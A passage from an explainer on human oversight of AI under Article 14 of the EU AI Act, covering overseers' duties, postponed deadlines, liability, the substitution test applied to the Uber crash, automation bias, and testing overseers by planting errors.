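- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
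- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight measures should suit the system's risks, setting and autonomy. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when making certain new rules for them.

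The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 mainly requires the maker to make oversight possible. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable for missing an error. But an employer could discipline her for it, and after an accident her formal power to stop the system would make her an obvious person to blame.

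A duty to oversee is unfair if a careful person could not perform it. Matthias, like Bainbridge, thinks people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or acts too fast for them. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the program's purpose, and a non-expert would have little basis for disagreeing. Skitka and colleagues' experiment on crews showed that awareness of automation bias is only a partial remedy.

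Safety specialists use the substitution test as a rough way to separate the overseer's fault from the system's. They ask whether another person with the same training, working conscientiously, would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. Vasquez fails the test because most conscientious operators would not have watched a television show. If she had been looking at the road and reacted two seconds late after a long, uneventful shift, she might well have passed, and most of the responsibility would then have been Uber's for relying on her.

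Employers can also measure how well their overseers detect errors. Some airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A hospital or a bank could similarly plant errors in an AI system's output, provided it removed them before they affected anyone. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so an employer could appoint a trained overseer with a stop button and still not know whether she catches one error in ten or nine. If tests showed that even attentive overseers usually missed a certain kind of error, it would be unfair to blame one of them for missing it, and the employer would need another safeguard.
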